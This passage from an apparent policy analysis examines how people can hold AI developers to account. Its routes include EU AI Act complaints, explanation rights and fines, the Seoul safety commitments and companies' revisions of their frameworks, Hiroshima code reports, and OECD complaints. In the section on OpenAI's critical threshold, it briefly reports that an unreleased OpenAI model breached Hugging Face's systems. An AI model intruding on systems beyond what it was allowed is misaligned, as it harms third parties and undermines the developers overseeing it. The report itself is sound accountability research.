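Complaints about two groups of AI systems go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission with exclusive responsibility for them. The first group is systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with several exceptions. The second is systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, a trade press article, names Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among these. People complain through an online form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints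 tool*. Both affected individuals and public interest organisations can use it, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. Complainants must identify themselves, but people who work with the companies concerned have a separate, anonymous channel. Businesses that build on someone else's general-purpose model also have their own channel for complaints about its developer.

This division could split the applicant's case between two authorities. If the company that sold the town its fraud model also trained the general-purpose model that it is built on, the AI Office supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the town.

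The AI Office may act on an individual's complaint but does not have to. But when a national authority sends a reasoned request about a system in the office's remit, the office must respond within four months, either by announcing that it will use its powers or by explaining why it won't. Someone who wants an answer may therefore do better to persuade a national authority to send a request.

The 2026 amendments also let a company under investigation offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. If the company breaks them, it faces fines and periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover per day. This process can make a company's promises enforceable, but only those it makes to settle an investigation.

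### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives the applicant a claim against the welfare office itself. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the office decided "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree. She must also consider the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

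Parts of the article favor her. It does not require a fully automated decision, so the caseworker's involvement does not defeat her claim. It is also enough that she herself considers the decision harmful to her rights.

The town could respond that its model looks for fraud and does not evaluate eligibility. That argument seems weak, because the recitals to the Act include deciding whether claimants are "legitimately entitled" to a benefit. The town could also invoke an exemption for systems that only prepare a human decision, but the exemption never covers profiling, and a model that predicts someone's honesty from her personal data is profiling her. The town's best argument on the facts is that it refused her because of the missing proof of income, not the score. The same dispute would arise under the Convention over whether the score "substantially informed" the decision.

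The dates also pose a problem. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) told consumers that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments did not change that article, and the law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that they leave unchanged any date they do not address. But Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, does not apply until 2 December 2027. The town can argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. It can also argue that the transitional rule suspends the whole Act for older systems, not just the duties on high-risk ones.

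The applicant can reply that the legislators postponed three named sections but not Article 86, and that anyone can read the list in Annex III without waiting for Article 6 to apply. The town probably has the better argument on the wording. If a court agreed with the town, she might have to wait until August 2030.

She may not need Article 86, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. It held that the scoring company must explain the procedure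 and principles it actually applied to her data. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against her right to know.

If the town's caseworkers nearly always turn down people with high scores, the applicant can use these rulings now, and the town normally has one month to answer. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that Article 86 may remain secondary to this older right. That looks correct when the score nearly decided the outcome. Article 86 adds most when the score played a real but smaller part.

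It is less clear how much an explanation must contain. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That standard appears in Article 14(2)(b) of the Convention but not in Article 86. Once the Convention is in force, a judge deciding what Article 86's "meaningful" requires could use it to reach BEUC's reading. Article 86 also sets no deadline, so an explanation could arrive too late for a welfare appeal.

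Many systems fall outside the article, including AI in critical infrastructure and, in general, AI in products such as medical devices. Annex III includes credit scoring but not tenant selection as such, so someone whom a private landlord rejected because of a fraud score would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

### Documents for equality bodies and other authorities

Article 77 is for public authorities that protect fundamental rights under EU law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Individuals and campaign groups cannot use it. These authorities can obtain any documentation that the Act requires someone to create or keep, if they need it for their work. If the documents do not show whether a high-risk system has breached fundamental rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system.

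The article originally let these bodies request documents directly from whoever held them. Since the amendments, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide access "without undue delay" and obtain the documents from the developer or user if necessary. The extra step could slow an investigation. However, the European Union's legislators stated that the bodies keep any powers under other laws to demand information directly, so a data protection authority can still approach the town itself.

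This may be the Act's most useful provision when bias against foreign-born applicants is suspected. A campaign group could take a few suspicious refusals to the equality body, which could then get the model's documentation and ask for tests. The provision also fits well with the Convention's requirement that authorities have access to records of risky systems. But an authority can only obtain documents that exist, and the Act may not require the town's supplier to produce most of them before 2030.

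### Fines

Under Article 99, authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%. People outside the authorities cannot demand a fine, and the person harmed receives none of the money.

These fines may not apply to the town, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Article 86 is also not on the list of provisions that carry the 3% fine. If the welfare office refuses to explain its decision, any penalty depends on national law, which may provide only for a warning or another non-monetary measure. The AI Office has wider powers over the companies it supervises and can fine them up to 3% for breaking any provision that applies to them. A platform that withheld an explanation about its own high-risk system could therefore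 risk a very large fine.

### Collective actions

Article 110 added the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce under Directive 2020/1828 on representative actions. Only organisations that a member state has approved as "qualified entities" may sue. They can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. They can also seek redress for consumers, such as compensation or a refund, where EU or national law provides for it.

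The directive covers claims by consumers against traders. Customers of a bank that breached the Act's rules on credit scoring could benefit, subject to the dates above. The housing benefit applicant could not use it, because a welfare office deciding on benefits is not acting as a trader and she is not its consumer. As a partial substitute, the GDPR lets her authorise a non-profit to complain and sue for her, even against a public authority. Some countries also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation.

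### Compensation

The AI Act contains no right to compensation. *Recital 170*, the European Commission's official copy of part of the Act's preamble, assumes that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whose rights AI systems harm. The EU therefore implements the Convention's duties on remedies through a law that relies on other laws for most of its remedies.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to ease the burden of proof for claimants. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Claimants would still have needed a basis for their claim in national law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

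The EU's new rules on defective products cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who has lost only a housing benefit, or whose complaint is discrimination, cannot use them.

The GDPR is more promising. It provides compensation for financial loss and for distress, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The applicant must still prove that a breach of data protection law caused the harm. The EU's race equality directive prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin in social benefits and housing, and once she shows facts that suggest the model discriminates in this way, the town has to disprove it. But the Court ruled in 2017 that a person's country of birth is not enough to establish ethnic origin, so evidence that the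 model scores foreign-born people higher might not be sufficient.

She could also sue over the missing explanation. EU law requires public authorities to pay damages for sufficiently serious breaches of rules that give rights to individuals, and Article 86, once it applies, is clearly such a rule. But to recover the lost benefit, she would have to persuade a judge that she would have appealed in time and won if she had received a proper explanation.

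## What companies promised in Seoul and whether they did it

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They also promised not to build or release a model whose risks they could not contain. Most of the large developers have published a plan. It is much harder to know whether they would keep the second promise, and in February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause.

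### The eight commitments

The text published by the UK government has eight numbered commitments, and outsiders can check some of them far more easily than others.

| | What each company promised | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Only what the company publishes |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close its models are | Whether thresholds exist, but hardly whether a model has crossed one |
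| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | The explanation |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model | The procedure, but hardly the decision |
| V | Keep investing in better risk assessment and safeguards | Very little |
| VI | Follow I to V, with assigned roles and enough resources | Roles if the company names them, resources rarely |
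| VII | Be open with the public about all of this, with exceptions | Whatever the company does not withhold |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | The explanation |

The most definite promise, to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, comes before the numbered list. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had met the deadline.

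Commitment IV matters more. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives real help to an amateur trying to make a pathogen. The company itself sets the threshold for whether that risk is intolerable, runs the tests, judges whether its safeguards bring the risk back down, and decides whether to go ahead. It should take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody else has to approve them. It should also be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but the text doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

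Companies may also change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. A company could read this as permission to rewrite anything in the numbered list, including the promise not to deploy. The wording allows that reading, though accepting it would leave very little of commitment IV.

The exceptions in commitment VII also leave the judgment to the company. It may withhold anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model failed a bioweapons test could help someone misuse it. But the company is also weighing the public's interest against its own trade secrets. It should still give the details to trusted actors, again "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, a company could comply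 by announcing that it involves no outsiders.

The commitments cover only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose best model is a year behind its rivals could also argue that most of the commitments do not apply to it yet.

### What someone could do with the text alone

The Seoul text makes clear that the company owes the duty, but this answers only the first of the five questions that decide whether a commitment is enforceable. The definiteness of the commitments varies from row to row in the table. The text does not specify who may complain, which body can decide or what sanction applies. It mentions governments as advisers and recipients of information, but sets no consequence for a company that refuses to tell its government anything.

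Someone in London who believes a signatory has released a dangerous model can write to the company or to a newspaper. A legal claim would have to rest on something other than the Seoul commitments, such as the law on misleading statements or a statute that requires safety frameworks.

### Who published a framework

Twenty companies have signed. The UK government last changed its list on 7 February 2025, when, as MLex (2025) reported, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, showed this position in December 2025:

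- **Published a safety framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Published something else:** IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices.
- **Published no framework:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

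METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had already counted the same twelve frameworks in March 2025, so none of the other eight companies published one in the next nine months.

Ten of the twelve companies with frameworks were among the original sixteen signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had frameworks before they signed, and Naver published one in June 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. xAI's was a draft, and the company took six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

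The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also looked at what the documents contained. Nine days after the deadline, it concluded that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

According to the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by other factors, such as how customers use a model, which could explain why Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds but not why it has no conditions for halting deployment or development.

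### Frameworks that changed after publication

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tracks how two companies revised their frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, xAI had dropped the commitment to external testing and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities.

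Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as AI that doubled the pace of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. Version 3 of its framework replaced this with AI that substantially accelerates progress from "historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) described its new definitions as sharper, but Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for lost precision, and on this example they are surely right. The new version also lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models.

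Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update tracks some risks earlier and raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

OpenAI has also made its release decisions depend partly on its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 revision, the company would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Previously, it had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Commitment IV contains no exception for competitors' conduct.

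Anthropic's revision attracted the most criticism. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest of these frameworks. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the commitment always had an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. In the second version, Anthropic extended it to cases where a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That version took effect in October 2024, five months after Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments.

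In version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and turned some of its stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) said it made these changes because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It replaced the old promises with a published list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding and a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months.

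The timing looks awkward. On 10 February, Anthropic (2023) announced on the policy's update page that its latest model did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped that obligation, though it had already published a report on the same model's sabotage risk.

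Whether version 3 breaks the Seoul commitments depends on the clause about evolving approaches. Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, as the clause requires. It later clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but commitment IV calls for a promise to stop, not just the freedom to do so. Although xAI's changes were smaller, they may be the clearer breach, because Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for them.

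thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They came round to it because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

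Outsiders mostly learn that a company has broken its own framework when the company tells them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed lapses that it judged to pose minimal risk, including finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months.

### OpenAI's critical threshold

Commitment IV came closest to a public test in August 2026, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack in OpenAI's own framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

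In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold and stopped much of its work with Astra until it could meet a stricter security standard. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model met the capability threshold. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

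This is roughly how commitment IV is supposed to work. OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, found a model close to it and slowed down, at some disadvantage to itself. But the public has only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools, and it is now rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. Hugging Face, which suffered an intrusion, would have to seek a remedy under other law because the Seoul text gives it no claim.

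Commitment VI, on roles and resources, is even harder to check. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, and people outside the company cannot easily determine which account is correct.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

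Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short report, which critics found thin, and it added more detail at the end of April.

In August 2025, sixty members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and to disclose which outside bodies test each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

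The parliamentarians had a good argument about the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is of little use to people who have already been using the model for weeks. But the companies promised only to "publicly report" what their models can and cannot do. The text sets no deadline and does not settle whether an experimental release counts as deployment. A court could have resolved both points, but the text gives no court the power to do so, and the parliamentarians could only write a letter.

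### How researchers have scored the companies

The most systematic check on promises of this kind concerns eight earlier voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The Seoul text repeats all eight in a paragraph on "current best practices". They include testing models by simulated attack, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and labelling AI-generated images.

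In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence on each indicator in the sixteen companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores before the team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of just over half. Ten of the sixteen companies have also signed the Seoul commitments, and their scores average about 63%, against 35% for the other six. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.

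The study is better evidence of how little the public can verify than of how many promises companies broke. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Scores can also be too high. Labelling AI-generated media scored 92%, largely because companies that make no image or audio models passed automatically.

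Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve safety frameworks using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored 25% or more for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These criteria are demanding, and the Seoul text does not require most of what they measure, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. But a company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, so difficulty alone cannot explain the low scores. Anthropic's score predates version 3 of its policy.

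### The case for voluntary promises

The UK and South Korea got sixteen companies to sign voluntary safety commitments in Seoul four days after the Council of Europe adopted its AI Convention. Nine months later, ten of those companies had published frameworks. The Convention is still not in force. Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped shape later laws that require developers to publish one. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) now publish separate documents to meet those legal duties.

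Voluntary promises can also reach companies that a Western legislature would struggle to bind. The UK government's press release emphasised the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates. Singer (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge that closely resembles the Seoul text but puts less emphasis on red lines that a model must not cross. Singer thinks the pledge could foreshadow Chinese regulation, as an earlier industry pledge did for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

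This wider reach has had mixed results. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, published a framework that promises annual external audits, and Stelling and colleagues rated its governance above that of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Neither the Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, nor any of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

### The case against them

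Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. Nobody monitored the White House commitments, and the Seoul text does not provide for monitoring either. Customers and governments may scrutinize companies less because of promises that nobody is checking.

A company that pauses development while its rivals continue loses money and influence, and the rivals may be less careful. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for dropping its pause commitment, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also take competitors' behaviour into account. If each company sets its standards by comparison with the others, one company lowering its standards gives the rest a reason to do the same.

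A binding rule would ease that problem, because no company would have to stop alone. Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's account of the competitive pressure and conclude from it that the company should push harder than it has so far for stronger regulation.

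## The Hiroshima code, its published reports and complaints to OECD contact points

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code comes with a questionnaire that companies answer in public. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 sets of answers. Nobody checks whether the answers are true, but they can help a complainant because each set is a dated statement by a named organisation. A separate OECD procedure lets people complain about what a company has done, whether or not it has answered the questionnaire.

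### The eleven actions

Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers of advanced AI should do the following:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent outside tests.
2. Look for weaknesses and misuse once a system is in use.
3. Report publicly what their systems can and cannot do.
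4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect models, data and servers, including against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Invest in research on safety and on reducing risks to society.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease.
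10. Help to develop technical standards and, where appropriate, use them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The third action is the easiest to check because it includes a transparency report for every "significant" new release. A company could argue about which releases are significant, but a missing report would be visible. It is hard to see how anyone could show a breach of the ninth action. The code also calls it unacceptable to develop systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety or human rights, but it neither defines "substantial" nor, unlike the Seoul text, asks companies to define it.

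The G7 governments wrote the code for companies to follow while the governments worked on more lasting rules. They also promised to develop ways of monitoring the code, and the result is the OECD's reporting framework, which opened in February 2025.

### The questionnaire

The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections that cover all of the code's eleven actions. Most questions are open-ended, such as how a company tests a system before it leaves development. At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge. A company that ticked the box knowing an answer was false would struggle to claim that the answer was a mistake.

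The form sets no length or format. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. The reports are hard to compare because some describe particular models and others describe the whole company.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire. It has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI, and it is updated for AI agents and simplified for small firms (OECD, 2026). The OECD's next review of the answers will use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026.

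### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and six more organisations reported before the end of that year. The OECD's public list shows another 35 reports in 2026, up to 19 November. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported in both years, and Google probably has too. Amazon reported only in 2025 and Cohere only in 2026.

Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never reported. By the time the new questionnaire launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Mistral. Amazon made the same pledge, but its only report is now more than a year old. Fewer than half of the organisations that pledged had published a 2026 report by 19 November.

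Only six of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have reported under the Hiroshima code. Some of the others may have been ineligible, because organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or one of its AI initiatives, or that has adopted its AI principles. According to Bogen and colleagues, this rule excluded organisations in the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based, even though the country's government supports the Hiroshima process.

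The growth in 2026 came largely from elsewhere. Ten of that year's reports are from France, which had none in 2025. France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of the new version. The French organisations include the Paris transport operator RATP and several small firms. A Korean preparatory school has reported twice. Wider participation may well spread good habits, but it provides little information about the most capable models.

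### Whether anyone checks the answers

The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* does describe some formal checks. Staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information that the public will not see, but they do not assess the substance.

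The OECD lists reporting organisations on a web page under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process). It may remove an organisation that knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted out of line with its report. Removal is the only sanction. An outsider can send the OECD evidence but has no right to a decision, and a company that loses its listing can keep selling its products.

Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and difficult to verify. Companies often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and they described safety tests without giving results such as error rates. An earlier University of Tokyo study, which Bogen and colleagues summarise, proposed scoring the reports, and participants objected. Their objection is understandable in a voluntary scheme, since a company that expects a bad score can stay away. But without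 scores or checks, a company with careful safety practices gains little advantage over one that just writes a good report.

### How three companies answered the question on testing

Question 1c asks how an organisation tests a system before it leaves the development stage, for instance by red teaming (attacking the system to find its flaws). OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answer at some length. The table lists statements from those answers alongside two from other parts of Microsoft's report.

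| Company | Statement | Could it prove false? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 100 outside testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o before its launch | Yes, from the list of testers |
| OpenAI | Its testing processes are "rigorous" | Hardly, because the word has no agreed measure |
| Microsoft | A team independent of its product teams manually tests models and products designated as high-risk | Yes, if the team skipped one |
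| Microsoft | Product teams "generally" test the rest themselves | Only if exceptions were common |
| Microsoft | It will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce | Not when made, unless the company never meant it |
| Microsoft | It plans to make its automated evaluations more accurate | No, because it is an aim |

OpenAI's claim about its testers is the most precise, but it covers only one model, from 2024. Microsoft's statement about its independent team is more useful to a critic because it describes a standing practice, so a single high-risk product that the team never tested would contradict it. Evidence of such a product would be hard to get, since Microsoft decides which products count as high-risk and holds the records. An employee or a regulator could find it, but a customer probably could not.

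An answer can also mislead by omission. In its section on types of risk, OpenAI wrote that models with a "High" capability score need sufficient safeguards before release. It did not mention that it had added an exception to its framework the same month, which rivals' releases can trigger.

Anthropic answered question 1c in one sentence, which refers the reader to a section of its own website. Most of Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consists of such references. The website has since changed, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page now discusses how the company complies with SB 53, a California law that the governor signed five months after the report. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its April 2025 answer would therefore need an archived copy of the page from that time.

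Where Anthropic answered directly, it made some firm claims. It said that it publishes a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) or an addendum to one with each model release, and that all its staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join. Anyone could disprove the first claim by finding one release without a card or addendum.

### The five questions applied to the code and the reports

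The code imposes no legal duty on any organisation, even one that has endorsed it and reported every year. Some of the eleven actions are specific enough to judge whether an organisation has complied, but the code gives no one a right to complain and does not empower any institution to rule on compliance.

The reports do better on the first two questions. A report identifies the company and the date, and makes some claims specific enough to test. Suppose a hospital buys a system partly because the supplier reported that an independent team examines all its high-risk products, and a former employee then reveals that nobody examined this one. The hospital cannot sue under the code, but it has a written statement that it relied on. Whether a false report makes a company liable depends on the law on misleading statements.

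### Complaints to a National Contact Point

The G7 code contains a less conspicuous link to a complaint procedure. Under the code, companies' activities should be in line with the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are recommendations from about fifty governments to companies that operate in or from their countries. The Guidelines cover human rights, consumer protection, disclosure and the use of technology. They are voluntary for companies, but each government has a binding obligation to run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies that may not have followed them.

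The Guidelines apply whether or not a company has endorsed the Hiroshima code. Someone could therefore file a complaint about Meta or xAI, which have never reported, as well as about OpenAI.

Anyone with a legitimate interest in the matter may complain, including a trade union or a civil society group that has suffered no harm itself. This makes the route wider than most courts' rules on standing. A complaint normally goes through these steps:

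1. The complainant writes to the contact point in the country where the problem arose, or in the company's home country if the first has none.
2. The contact point makes an initial assessment. It asks whether the issue is serious and supported by evidence, and whether the company has a connection to it.
3. If it accepts the complaint, it offers mediation, which either side may refuse.
4. It publishes a final statement, with any agreement the two sides have reached and usually with recommendations if they have not.

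Contact points cannot award compensation, impose a fine or make a company hand over documents. The British contact point is willing to state that a company failed to follow the Guidelines, while the American one has traditionally kept to mediation. A few governments add their own consequences. Canada, for example, can withdraw its diplomats' trade support from a company that refuses to take part in the complaint process.

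The housing benefit applicant could not use this procedure against the town, because it is not a multinational enterprise. But if a multinational supplied the fraud model, she or a campaign group could complain that it had failed to check the model for bias. Mediation might lead the company to promise to test the model and publish the results. It would not restore her benefit, and the time limit for her welfare appeal would keep running.

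### A spyware case and the OECD's guidance on AI

A British case about spyware shows what an AI complaint could achieve. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained that the British-based company Gamma International had supplied Bahrain with software that the authorities used to spy on activists. In its 2015 final statement, the British contact point said it could not confirm the sale, but it found that Gamma had fallen short of the Guidelines because it lacked a human rights policy and proper checks on its customers. It also criticised the company for failing to cooperate. Gamma did not have to pay a fine or compensate the activists.

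Someone complaining about an AI company would face the same problem of proof, since usually only people inside the company know what happened during a model's safety tests. A Hiroshima report helps because it puts the company's own account of its practices on record. A company could give critics less to quote by publishing less, but the Gamma case suggests that a contact point may treat missing policies as a failing in themselves.

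Complainants have also had a more detailed standard to cite since 19 February 2026, the date that Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, gives for the publication of the OECD's guidance. Due diligence here means the process by which a company finds, prevents and answers for the harm it may cause. The OECD (2026) sets out six steps:

1. Make responsible conduct part of company policy and management.
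2. Identify actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track whether this works.
5. Tell the public what the company has done.
6. Provide or support a remedy where appropriate.

The guidance covers companies that supply data, computing power or money for AI, companies that build it, and ordinary businesses that use it, such as banks. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD separates it from questions of legal liability but says it can inform contact points' decisions on alleged violations of the Guidelines. Australia's contact point (AusNCP) has publicised the guidance in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

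For each step, the OECD lists matching provisions in other AI texts. The fifth step, on telling the public, corresponds to the Hiroshima code's provisions on sharing information and disclosing policies. The OECD lists no Hiroshima provision for the sixth step, on remedies. This is the code's main weakness for victims, and the Guidelines partly make up for it. The possible remedies the OECD lists include compensation, an apology and shutting down the system.

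OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that follows the Guidelines, had lobbied for a stronger text. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* objects that the guidance does not list the many harms AI can do to people, workers and the environment, or address governments that misuse AI. The network still advises groups to cite the guidance in complaints. That seems sound, since a contact point is more likely to fault a company for skipping a step the OECD has written down than for breaking a general principle.

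### Japan's AI law

Japan led the Hiroshima process as chair of the G7 in 2023, and its companies have supported the questionnaire more than most. Nine of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed were Japanese. Japan has built the Hiroshima texts into guidance and passed a law that encourages companies to follow such guidance, but it has not made the code binding.

In the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business, issued in April 2024, two Japanese ministries included the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI systems and told developers of those systems to follow the code.
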